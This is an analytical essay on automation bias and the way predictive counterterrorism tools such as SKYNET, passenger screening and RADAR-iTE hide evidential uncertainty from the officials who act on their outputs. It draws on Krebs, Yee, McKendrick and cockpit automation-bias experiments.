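# Automation bias and hidden uncertainty in counterterrorism decisions that rely on predictive technology

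## What predictive tools do in counterterrorism

To stop attacks before they happen, counterterrorism agencies must judge from incomplete evidence who is planning violence, who is helping, and who merely shares a name or a phone contact with someone involved. Software now informs many of these judgements. A predictive technology infers from data something nobody has directly observed, such as a person's identity, affiliation or future conduct. The term covers programs that identify faces in a crowd as well as programs that estimate who may turn violent.

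Predictive tools in counterterrorism are usually decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options and leave the formal decision to a person. That person may show automation bias by relying on the output more than its reliability and the other available evidence justify. The output may also not show its evidential uncertainty, which is the doubt that comes from gaps, errors or ambiguity in the evidence behind it. Masking is the loss of information about this uncertainty before it reaches the decision-maker.

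Customs and Border Protection, part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), reported 83 uses of AI for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement, also part of DHS, reported 51, nearly double its total for the year before. DHS classed 35 law-enforcement uses as "high impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other serious effects. These figures include uses for purposes other than counterterrorism.

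### From data to action

For example, a security service may want to find couriers who carry messages for an armed group. It has phone metadata for a whole country, which shows who called whom, when and from where, but not the content of the calls. It also knows the phone numbers of a few couriers. Software identifies patterns in how those couriers use their phones, then scores every other user by how closely their habits resemble the couriers'.

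One of those users is a travelling salesman. His score is high because he moves between cities, makes short calls and often switches his phone off. It is above the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert or declares a match, so an analyst receives an alert. She then carries out human review, a person's check of the output before anyone acts on it. She may look up the man's employer and close the file. But if she has only the alert and the metadata that produced it, her check adds little. The service then drops the matter, watches him, passes his name to the border police, or takes harsher action.

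The salesman is a false positive, a person wrongly flagged. A real courier whose score falls below the threshold is a missed case. Lowering the threshold catches more couriers but also flags more people like the salesman, and raising it has the opposite effect. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate, the proportion of the screened population that has the feature sought. For terrorism the base rate is tiny, so even a tool with a low error rate can flag mostly innocent people.

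SKYNET, a real US National Security Agency system known from leaked documents, worked much like this. *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (McKendrick, 2019), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, describes how the system analysed the metadata of 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan for patterns matching a small group of known couriers. It reportedly flagged only 0.008 per cent of people wrongly, but at a setting where it missed half of the known couriers. Across tens of millions of people, even that rate would wrongly flag thousands. McKendrick concludes that the model was not effective in its own right, though its results suggested that seemingly harmless data can have some predictive value.

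### Five kinds of tool

SKYNET used machine learning, in which developers give a program data and the program builds its own model from them. Many other counterterrorism tools do not use machine learning, and this difference affects who can explain an alert.

Passenger screening began with lists and written rules. The *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (DHS, 2017) describes how CBP checks travellers against the government's terrorist watchlist, outstanding warrants, and patterns that officers have drawn from experience, past cases, trends and raw intelligence. The system gives risk scores to cargo but not to travellers, and officers review each match. CBP uses the same system to look for anything from contraband farm products to terrorism, as the law and policy site Just Security points out. CBP has since added machine learning to some of this work. Diane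 Sabatino, a senior official there, spoke on the podcast episode *Securing the Border* of using it "in our targeting models", which doesn't specify how much of passenger screening it covers.

European law is stricter. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), ruled that the national units that screen air passengers may not use self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. It also noted a "fairly substantial" number of false positives in 2018 and 2019. The court therefore held that the scheme's suitability depends essentially on staff properly checking the hits by non-automated means.

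Investigators have long used phone and contact data to work outwards from a known suspect to the people he calls and the people they call, which requires no machine learning. Newer tools such as SKYNET search the routine activity of a whole population for people nobody suspected. Some tools also combine several kinds of surveillance. *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* (Ramati, 2025) examines an AI tool that the Israeli Security Agency used between 2015 and 2017 to try to identify individual attackers in the Occupied Palestinian Territories before they struck.

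Individual risk assessment starts with a person the police already know. Germany uses RADAR-iTE, whose name is a German acronym for a rule-based analysis of the acute risk posed by potential Islamist terrorists. The Federal Criminal Police developed it with forensic psychologists from the University of Constance, the broadcaster DW reported. *Instrument des Bundeskriminalamtes zur Risikobewertung potentieller islamistischer Gewalttäter* (2017), the federal government's written answer to members of parliament, explains how it works. A trained officer, usually in a state police force, answers yes, no or insufficient information to 73 items on matters such as past violence, weapons, time in war zones, ties to the radical scene and social ties. A fixed calculation then rates the person's risk as moderate, conspicuous or high. The rating serves only to set initial priorities, and in 2017 the government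 was developing a second stage to examine high-risk cases more closely.

As the government describes it, RADAR-iTE is a structured assessment instrument, in which an officer fills in a questionnaire and applies a set calculation. Clesle and colleagues (2024) review it alongside similar instruments, such as VERA-2R and TRAP-18. *States' Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022), a commentary published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation, treats it as AI, but nothing in the government's description supports that. Police can in principle trace a "high" rating back to the answers that produced it, which is often impossible with a machine-learning model, though this does not make the rating more accurate.

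Computer vision is software that finds and labels objects in images, and modern versions rely on machine learning. Just Security describes a CBP system that tells people, animals and vehicles apart at the border. Armed forces want similar abilities in drones. In *Predictive Technologies in Preventive Counterterrorism* (2021), the legal scholar Shiri Krebs notes that Australia put a further $115 million into a combat drone with an AI targeting system in March 2021. But a lot of drone footage is interpreted without such software, by a soldier who looks at a screen and decides what the shapes are. Krebs reasonably treats both as reliance on technology, although the software makes the inference in the first case and the soldier makes it in the second.

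Facial recognition also relies on machine learning. The software converts a face into a set of numbers, compares them with those of stored faces and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. It infers identity, so a mistake can attach one person's record to somebody else. Joshua Powell, CBP's deputy chief AI officer, said on HSDF The Podcast that the agency uses facial recognition to verify travellers.

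### From a second look to a strike

A match in the American passenger system may lead only to extra questions and a bag search. Being on the US watchlist can have more serious consequences, including travel delays and denied boarding, according to HSToday's summary of work by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body. People can face these consequences because officials mistake them for someone on the list, or because they remain on it without good reason. ICCT reports that German authorities can use wiretaps inside the home, electronic monitoring and preventive detention against people at high risk. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities have often sent people picked out by an AI system to "reeducation centres", where they may be held indefinitely without charge or trial. The most severe outcome is a lethal strike, for which drone imagery can supply the evidence that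 a house or a group of men is a target.

How much error is tolerable depends on where a tool sits along this range. A false alarm that delays a traveller by ten minutes is far less serious than one that leads to a detention order. Human review is supposed to stop errors before they cause severe harm, but agencies can also treat it as a reason to worry less. Just Security found that in many cases DHS appears to have concluded that a tool does not affect people's rights if a human reviews its output, even where the tool is part of a process that probably does.

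Mistakes that review misses are hard to discover later. In a criminal trial, a defence lawyer could examine the evidence, but preventive measures apply before any attack and often outside the criminal courts. The people subject to them may not know what they would have to rebut. The German federal government refused to tell parliament which RADAR-iTE items raise or lower a person's risk, citing the welfare of the state, and it does not plan to inform people of their rating. In Britain, a special tribunal hears complaints against the intelligence services and conducts some of its procedures in secret. Researchers also struggle to get information. Ramati needed interviews, freedom-of-information requests and extensive legal proceedings to study one tool. The CJEU, by contrast, has ruled that air passengers must be able to understand the screening criteria well enough to decide whether to go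 to court.

Even if a government lifted the secrecy, some outcomes would never become known. If police detain a man with a high rating and no attack follows, nobody can tell from this alone whether the detention prevented an attack or he had never planned one. Some missed cases, however, end in an attack and a public inquiry. Agencies therefore learn about attackers they overlooked far more often than about people they watched for no reason, and one would expect this to push thresholds down.

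### The case for the tools

Preventing attacks involves prediction with or without a computer, and McKendrick argues that predictive tools should be compared with how agencies predict now. People cannot read all the data that might reveal a plot, or see patterns that run across many variables at once. After four attacks in Britain in 2017, an official review called for a step change in the use of data to detect activity of concern. McKendrick also cites a report that an experimental algorithm had marked the Manchester bomber as worth closer investigation before his attack. The case is striking, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm works unless we also know how many other people it marked.

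McKendrick makes the counterintuitive argument that automated analysis could be less intrusive than the usual alternative, in which the state keeps everybody's data so that analysts can search them later. A program could instead scan the data early and delete most of them without a human reading them, which might intrude less on most people. Better prediction could also reduce the number of people under close surveillance. In her hypothetical airport, a model halves the number of passengers pulled aside for searches, and the authorities publish that result to answer suspicions of ethnic profiling. McKendrick concedes that people who know software is always scanning them may feel watched and speak less freely.

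She adds that predictive AI might curb human bias. Human judgement is not neutral. Germany's constitutional court, for example, struck down a search for "sleeper" terrorists that had started from traits such as religion, which officials had chosen based on their impressions of earlier attacks. A model can inherit the same prejudice from its data, but an agency can measure the model's errors for each group and compare them with those of other methods. It can seldom do this with an officer's hunch.

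McKendrick's argument is conditional on tools being validated before use, and she insists that an output should be "a cue for human attention" and never proof. She also accepts that predicting terrorism accurately enough may prove impossible. *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis* is stricter, arguing that agencies should use machine learning at most to identify particular individuals already deemed terrorists, and never to pick possible terrorists out of a wider class. That rule might allow facial recognition of a known suspect, but it would exclude SKYNET.

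### Krebs's three claims

McKendrick's conditions depend on the reviewer understanding how reliable the output is. Krebs doubts that the technology allows this. She supports her view with three main claims in *Predictive Technologies and Opaque Epistemology in Counterterrorism Decision-Making* (2021), a chapter in a book on the UN Security Council and anti-terrorism law.

1. People tend to take the outputs as objective, complete and neutral, and this masks the subjective and speculative steps that went into them.
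2. Decision-makers come to accept uncertainty as a sufficient basis for action, so that an administrative process replaces a judicial one.
3. Mistaken decisions often go unaccounted for, because the technology takes the blame for what people decided.

In her shorter essay of the same year, Krebs adds that such tools can numb human judgement. She based her case on the Security Council's sanctions regime and on military operations. In the strikes she describes, the machine's output was largely imagery that somebody had to interpret. A border officer with a watchlist match or a detective with a RADAR-iTE rating works with a different kind of output under different pressures, so her claims need separate evidence in those settings.

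## How a prediction hides the uncertainty of its evidence

Krebs claims that predictive tools mask doubt, which can be of two kinds. Better evidence could reduce evidential uncertainty, but some doubt would remain even with perfect evidence. A security service might know everything a man has done and still not know whether he will attack, because he has not decided. Agencies can do little about that second kind of doubt, but they can often improve weak evidence if someone notices that it is weak.

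### Where doubt enters and where it disappears

Suppose again that a security service is searching phone metadata for couriers. Its records have gaps because some calls go through encrypted apps, some families share a handset, and some shops register SIM cards to the wrong name. The program receives only the calls the service collected, and nothing in its input marks the missing ones, so this uncertainty is lost at the start. Krebs similarly argues that in drone images, the missing details stay invisible while the partial picture takes up the viewer's attention.

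*Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis*, Yee's paper in *Philosophy of Science*, points out that unknown perpetrators committed nearly half of the attacks recorded between 2002 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, which most researchers use to train predictive models. A model trained on the remaining attacks may partly learn what makes an attacker easy to identify. Germany's RADAR-iTE questionnaire lets an officer answer "insufficient information", but a colleague who sees only the final rating cannot tell how many times the officer did so.

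A machine-learning program also needs labels, the known answers from which it learns. The couriers in the training data are labeled as couriers because an analyst decided that they were. The analyst may have relied on a confession, a guess or a tip from a rival, but the label is the same "yes" in each case. Labels can also follow from policy. According to research cited by Yee, the Obama administration before 2012 routinely left men and boys killed by drones out of its counts of collateral damage, treating them as combatants by default. A model trained on such records would learn to classify a dead man of military age as a combatant. It would also do well in testing, because the test would use the same labels.

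No record shows directly that a person is a terrorist, so developers measure something they can observe instead, such as how closely a person's phone habits resemble a courier's. They make this substitution long before an analyst sees an alert, and the name they give the output often conceals it. An alert headed "possible courier" looks like a finding about a person's role, but the evidence shows only how he uses his phone.

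Even with good data and labels, a model makes mistakes. Developers usually estimate how many by testing it on cases they held back from training, and the estimate holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, cites research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases. If couriers change their habits, the program still produces scores in the same format, so an analyst cannot tell from a score of 0.9 that the last test took place two years ago.

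Somebody also has to set the threshold for an alert, because data alone cannot settle how to trade missed couriers against false positives. If the threshold is 0.7, a phone user who scores 0.71 produces the same alert as one who scores 0.99, and one who scores 0.69 produces none. The analyst sees an alert that looks like a fact about the phone user and does not show that somebody chose the threshold.

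### Three good links and a weak chain

Doubts also compound when a conclusion depends on several steps. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80 per cent likely that a phone belongs to a suspect, 80 per cent likely that he is carrying it, and 80 per cent likely that its pattern of contacts shows membership of an armed group. To conclude that a member of the group is now at the phone's location, she needs all three links to hold. If they are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others, the probability is

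0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or little better than a coin toss. Yet if the software turns each link into a "yes" before passing it on, the screen shows "match".

The man might belong to the group even if the reasoning about his phone is wrong, but membership is so rare that this possibility adds almost nothing to the probability that he does. For the same reason, 80 per cent is a generous figure for what a contact pattern can show.

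Real links are seldom independent. The general rule for links A, B and C is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and the conditional probabilities can differ a lot from 0.8. Imagine 100 cases like this one, with each link failing in 20 of them. If the links always fail together, perhaps because they all rest on one informant who is either right about everything or wrong about everything, all three hold in 80 cases. If they never fail together, 60 cases contain a failure and only 40 survive. So unless the analyst knows how the links depend on each other, she can conclude only that the probability lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. It falls towards the bottom of that range if, say, the contacts look suspicious mainly when the suspect's cousin has borrowed the phone, because the pattern is then most incriminating when the wrong man is holding it.

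Each uncertain link in a chain of inference makes the conclusion less likely, but independent pieces of evidence for the same claim make it more likely. If a neighbour and a camera both place the suspect beside the phone, he is more likely to be there. An analyst who sees three ticks on a screen may not know whether they stand for three links in a chain or three independent pieces of evidence for one claim.

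Officials in American drone operations have attributed phones to the wrong people. Yee quotes a whistleblower who leaked documents on the strikes and described a "stunning" number of such cases. According to the whistleblower, officials sometimes realised only months or years later that "it was his mother's phone the whole time". We cannot tell from one person's recollection how often this happened, but the account shows how long such an error can go unnoticed.

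Chains of software also hide the uncertainty of the evidence. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when one model's output becomes another's input. They also describe a feedback loop in which a biased model leads an agency to collect more data with the same bias, and the model then assigns higher confidence to its predictions about the new data.

### How organisations absorb uncertainty

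People discarded doubt in this way long before predictive software existed. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when somebody draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences without the evidence. The recipient can do little to check them and has to trust the sender, which gives the sender influence over the decision.

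In the phone example, a technician may know that the link to the suspect is only 80 per cent likely but write "suspect's phone" in the file. The next analyst then works from that label without seeing the uncertainty. Most offices would not consider either of them careless.

Governments could hardly work without intelligence reports that leave out some doubts. *AI and Expertise*, which Martin wrote under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making. A minister cannot read every intercept, and a report that reproduced every doubt would be useless to her.

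Hughes and colleagues set out a deliberate version of the process, which they call dimensionality reduction. An analyst would start with several technical measures of a model, such as its error rates at different thresholds and the origin of its training data. She would simplify these into two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine them into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help her choose a standard term such as "likely" for her report. A minister who reads that term can't see the steps behind it, but the analyst still knows them and can answer questions. With a software alert, an officer can get an answer only if the developers kept the intermediate figures and somebody can retrieve them.

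People are less likely to ask such questions when they are working fast. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms reward speed and legibility, which makes restraint in judgement harder to sustain, usually without any immediate error to warn people. This is an argument about the profession, not a measured effect. A recent case shows how fast people can act on a finished report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began making plans in response. The report was false, and somebody had used AI in producing it.

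### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies have formal standards for analysis that are meant to limit this loss. They stem from a law Congress passed after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, according to the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issues the standards as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

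ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) distinguish an analyst's judgement of how likely an event is from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Analysts express likelihood in one of seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent), with "likely" meaning 55 to 80 per cent. Confidence depends on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's grasp of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. They should also name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and explain how these affect the analysis.

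A single score doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose two men both score 0.7, but the agency has five years of complete phone records for the first and only two weeks of records and a disputed tip for the second. New evidence could easily change the second man's score, so it makes sense to collect more before taking serious action against him. More evidence may barely change the first man's score, so the agency has to decide with what it has. An officer who sees only "0.7" has no reason to treat the two men differently.

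In the three-link example, if each 0.8 is a rough estimate that could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, the product could be anything from 0.22 to 0.73. The calculated product, 0.51, is the estimated likelihood, and the wide range is a reason for low confidence in it. A screen that shows only "match" leaves out both the likelihood and the range.

Analysts have also struggled to distinguish likelihood from confidence. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, part of the US intelligence community, reported that agencies disagreed about the criteria for confidence levels, that most products appeared to default to "moderate", and that senior readers found the statements confusing. The two concepts are also partly related. The paper calls it nonsense to judge something "almost certainly" true with "low confidence", since nobody with poor evidence should be almost certain. It also quotes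 an analyst who thought colleagues were trying to convey "on one scale concepts that require at least two scales". That description also fits a risk score fairly well.

ODNI's rules apply to the analytic products of intelligence agencies and exempt purely law-enforcement information. An alert that a border agency generates from its own enforcement records can therefore reach an officer with no statement of confidence.

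### Krebs's "opaque epistemology"

Krebs uses "opaque epistemology" in the title of *Predictive Technologies and Opaque Epistemology in Counterterrorism Decision-Making* to mean, roughly, a way of establishing facts that hides how anyone arrived at them. The three problems she identifies are parts of one argument, and some of its premises are stronger than others.

Krebs starts from the premise that counterterrorism bodies accept lower standards of certainty and proof when they rely on predictive technologies, and that the UN Security Council has made this acceptable. The Council's sanctions began in 1999 with restrictions on the Taliban and later extended to Al-Qaida and ISIS. *How UN counterterrorism sanctions are made* explains that a committee acting for the Council lists suspected terrorists, and every member state must then freeze the suspects' assets and ban them from travelling. The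 paper calls the regime's human rights deficit "well known". In 2017 the Council also required states to build their own watchlists or databases of suspects, according to Just Security's *Watchlisting the World*. Krebs argues that by legitimising weak and opaque evidence in this setting, the Council helped to justify it elsewhere, including on the battlefield.

Her next premise is that people see the outputs as objective, complete and neutral. Governments encourage this view. ICCT describes a dominant narrative in which AI predicts more accurately than people do and without their emotional biases. *The (Big) Data-security assemblage* (Aradau and Blanke, 2015) found a similar attitude to phone metadata. People decide what to record and how to structure it so that computers can process it, but security officials have presented the metadata as raw material that becomes significant only after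 analysis. These sources show how officials talk about the tools in public, but not what an analyst believes when an alert appears.

From there Krebs argues that doubt becomes the normal basis for knowledge and that an administrative process replaces a judicial one. In *Counterterrorism & Predictive Technologies with Dr. Shiri Krebs*, a talk for the Australian research network AVERT, she said that as a result "data-generated avatars" replace real people, who cannot effectively refute them. The salesman with a courier's phone habits has such an avatar. A court could hear him explain his job, but an official working from the file may never speak to him. Her last premise is that people blame the technology when a decision proves wrong. If so, the agency has less reason to look for the doubt it missed.

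The point about refutation is the best supported, because so much secrecy surrounds ratings and watchlists. I put much less weight on the role of the Security Council. A committee does not use predictive technology merely by listing names that governments supply, and armed forces had their own reasons to rely on drone images. To show that the Council's standards influenced a particular strike, we would need evidence of what the strike's planners had in mind.

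There is also a tension in Krebs's argument, since officials who take the outputs as objective and complete would not seem to be embracing uncertainty. The two claims are compatible if they describe different people. Those who design a programme may knowingly accept weak evidence, while the officer at the end of the chain sees a result that looks firm. On that reading, Krebs has described uncertainty absorption, with the added problem that the person affected cannot access the evidence either.

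### Whether anyone can measure "terrorist"

Fully disclosing the weaknesses of every output would resolve much of what Krebs objects to, but it would not resolve Yee's objection, because an error rate is of little use if the model measures the wrong thing. Yee raises three problems, which he names with terms from the philosophy of measurement.

Construct legitimacy concerns whether a concept should be in the model. Yee cites a review of more than 100 definitions of terrorism, which suggested that they had at most one element in common, the production of violence. The choice of definition changes a model's results. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, state forces killed civilians in nearly twice as many instances as non-state groups did, so a model that counts only non-state violence as terrorism gives a very different picture of the country from one that also counts state violence.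 A program needs a precise definition, so it applies one answer to everybody, even in borderline cases that human analysts could debate.

Criterion validity concerns whether a model agrees with other measures that researchers already accept. Yee's evidence on this is weaker. He contrasts two models built on satellite data. One reportedly predicted the weapon used in an attack with 95 per cent accuracy, while the other had a false positive rate as high as 21 per cent when predicting attacks. The contrast shows little about whether the models disagree, because they predicted different things and the two percentages measure different kinds of performance.

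Construct validity, in the narrow sense, is whether a measure reliably tracks what its designers intended. It can fail as the meaning of a word shifts. In the 1790s "terrorism" referred to violence by the French state, and a model trained on those cases would miss almost every modern attacker. The example is deliberately extreme, but Yee thinks milder drift can occur within a few years.

Because of these problems, Yee would use machine learning only to find particular, known individuals, and only with enough data about them. The search for Osama bin Laden, for example, did not require a general theory of what a terrorist is. Yee reports that even Nexus 7, a US military tool for tracking known individuals and groups in Iraq and Afghanistan, was at best 70 per cent accurate.

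The difference between a definite object and a contested category also appears in other intelligence work. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, describe software that searched satellite images of south-eastern China for missile sites. It matched human analysts' accuracy of 90 per cent and worked eighty times faster. People can check whether a missile site exists. Blanchard and Taddeo also found that commentators were generally pessimistic about using AI to predict events below the level of whole populations.

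Yee's argument seems strongest against models that look for "terrorists" in general. An agency could avoid much of the problem with definitions by choosing a narrower target, such as whether a person already on file attempts an attack within a year. Yee allows that a model may be permissible if one agency uses it in isolation under its own definitions, so his argument permits more than his conclusion suggests. But it is hard to find enough cases to train a model on a narrow target. SKYNET looked for couriers, a narrower target than "terrorists", and had only a small group of known couriers to learn from.

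### What British officials made of AI-derived intelligence

The CETaS study, commissioned by Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, offers some evidence on whether decision-makers take such outputs as objective. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible machine-learning classifier.

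The officials were more suspicious than Krebs's account suggests. They examined the AI-derived findings much more closely than they usually would other intelligence, and all of them disliked relying on a model that nobody could interpret. They wanted corroboration from other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish its cause, and they considered its output a reason to investigate but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action.

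But suspicion did not make the participants good judges of the evidence. Only a minority asked for details such as how the models had been trained or how they had performed in evaluation. Participants with technical knowledge led the conversation, which left others out of parts of it. One participant admitted, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

I take this as real but limited evidence against the idea that officials naturally defer to AI. The participants knew that researchers were watching and that the findings came from AI. The study also excluded operational and tactical decisions, which is where Krebs finds her examples. In everyday work, officials might not be told that a finding came from AI. Most interviewees thought a final report usually need not say more than that AI had played a part, and Hughes and colleagues accept that some uses need no mention. One reason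 to say so little is that technical detail can lead readers to give a tool more weight than other sources. One participant thought that a report which required any skill or interpretation from its reader "has gone wrong".

### Whether analysts' prose is any better

It is fair to blame predictive tools for hiding doubt only if an alternative hides less. The obvious alternative is an analyst's written judgement, which has a poor record. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce that estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. He recalled in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

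Half a century later, the Butler Review found that British analysts, working without algorithms, had not properly reflected the limits of their intelligence in their assessments of Iraq's weapons. Readers also add confusion. Yee cites a study in which about a quarter of experts, and as many as half or more of non-experts, were inconsistent when they translated words such as "likely" into numbers.

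A calibrated number can express uncertainty better than a phrase such as "serious possibility", which nobody can mark right or wrong. A system is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.7, the conclusion proves true about 70 per cent of the time. Anyone with the outcomes can check this. Numbers can also carry uncertainty through a chain of inference. If every program in the phone example passed on 0.8 instead of "yes", and somebody estimated how the links depend on each other, the last screen could show 0.51 instead of "match". The screen omits the uncertainty because designers chose to discard it, and they could choose to keep it. Hughes and colleagues add that research in many fields has consistently found that statistical tools improve human decisions.

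The US Defense Intelligence Agency once reported likelihood and confidence separately. In January 1976 it began to put percentages in two of its major product lines, according to an article in the CIA's journal. The National Intelligence University reports that the agency used letters alongside the percentages to show how much analysts trusted the source material. The agency later dropped the experiment.

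Machine prediction can in principle expose doubt that prose would hide, but this is a weaker defence of the tools agencies actually use. A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a calibrated probability. Developers need many cases with known outcomes to calibrate it, and counterterrorism has few. If those cases are labelled wrongly, calibration reproduces the errors. Even a well-calibrated score of 0.51 needs an accompanying statement of how good the underlying evidence is.

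Analysts also have to use an uncertainty estimate once they have it. Better displays and training may help, but researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, report that it is still unclear how analysts engage with the uncertainty information from newer AI systems, or how much it affects their trust in those systems.

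## What automation bias is, and what it is not

A fuller account of the evidence helps only if people still weigh it after a machine has offered an answer. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits in the 1990s found that people often stop weighing it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in a 1996 book chapter to describe how people use a machine's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. The term has since spread to security policy. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) applies it to soldiers and officials who over-rely on a system "even in the face of contradictory evidence".

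### Errors of omission and commission

An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. For example, a security service might ignore a terrorist group's courier because he scored below the threshold, even though his habits would worry an analyst. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong alert or instruction without checking it, or despite signs that it is wrong. For example, an analyst might have a travelling salesman followed because the system flagged him, even though his employer's records, already in the file, explain his movements.

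*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how her team measured both errors. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

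*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to describe the same experiment and reports that students without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true for the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events, students with the aid gave more correct responses on average.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
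| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid caused a new kind of error but still improved the students' overall performance. If their success rates on each kind of event stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. The same tool can therefore help in one setting and do harm in another, depending on how often it fails.

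### Why people stop checking

Checking a machine's recommendation takes effort, and that effort seems wasted when the machine is usually right. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithms and organisational responsibility, describes following the recommendation as a mental shortcut that replaces the search for information. But people might also look at the other evidence and then discount it, which would be harder to fix.

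Skitka tried to separate these explanations. She asked 70 students to imagine that they were pilots with a failing engine. The computer indicated that one engine was failing and the gauges indicated the other, and the students learned how reliable each source was before choosing which engine to shut down. Over 18 such choices they showed no overall preference for the computer, averaging 0.01 on a scale from -1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). Most people followed the more reliable source. Scenarios with a car and a nuclear reactor also produced no general preference for the machine. This suggests that the students in the flight simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges. But Skitka's scenarios were easier than intelligence work in one important respect, because nobody gives an analyst an exact reliability figure for every source.

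The machine's perceived authority explains less than one might expect. Students in the flight experiment thought that the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, and they still followed it into error. Perceptions did matter somewhat. Students who believed that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. (Skitka's text at one point describes this relationship the other way round, but the correlations she reports are negative.)

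People may also feel that the machine shares the responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, though they answered that question afterwards and may have been explaining their mistakes. Officials could also defer if they expect more blame for wrongly overruling a machine than for wrongly following it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy looked for such blame effects in two survey experiments about judges, using three representative American samples, and found no support for them. But they studied the public's reactions, and an officer who overrules an alert is likely to worry more about her supervisor or the inquiry that would follow an attack.

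People under time pressure or a heavy workload have less opportunity to check a system's output. Studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. High stakes should reduce it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) cites research in which people relied less blindly on AI when a mistake, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, would hurt them. The stakes in counterterrorism are high, but a false positive mostly harms the wrongly flagged suspect, while the officer may have to answer for a missed attack.

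People also check a tool less when its accuracy is steady. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people monitoring a simulated cockpit missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it rose and fell. Human review can therefore contribute less than an agency may assume, even when results improve. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and its reviewer catches half of the errors, so 10 get through. The developers then cut the errors to four, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches only one. Three errors now get through, a large improvement, but the reviewer catches a quarter of the errors instead of half.

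### When following the machine is right

Following a machine is not in itself a mistake. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on American aircraft carriers, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than even an elite pilot can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

The comparison is usually closer. Suppose an officer and a machine each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a traveller is the person on a watchlist. The officer alone would get 70 right and the machine 80, and they make their mistakes independently. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of cases, and the same multiplication gives the rest of the table.

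| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 56 | 14 |
| Officer wrong | 24 | 6 |

The officer gets 80 right if she always follows the machine and 70 if she always ignores it. If she could choose the right answer every time she and the machine disagreed, she would get 94, missing only the six cases that both get wrong.

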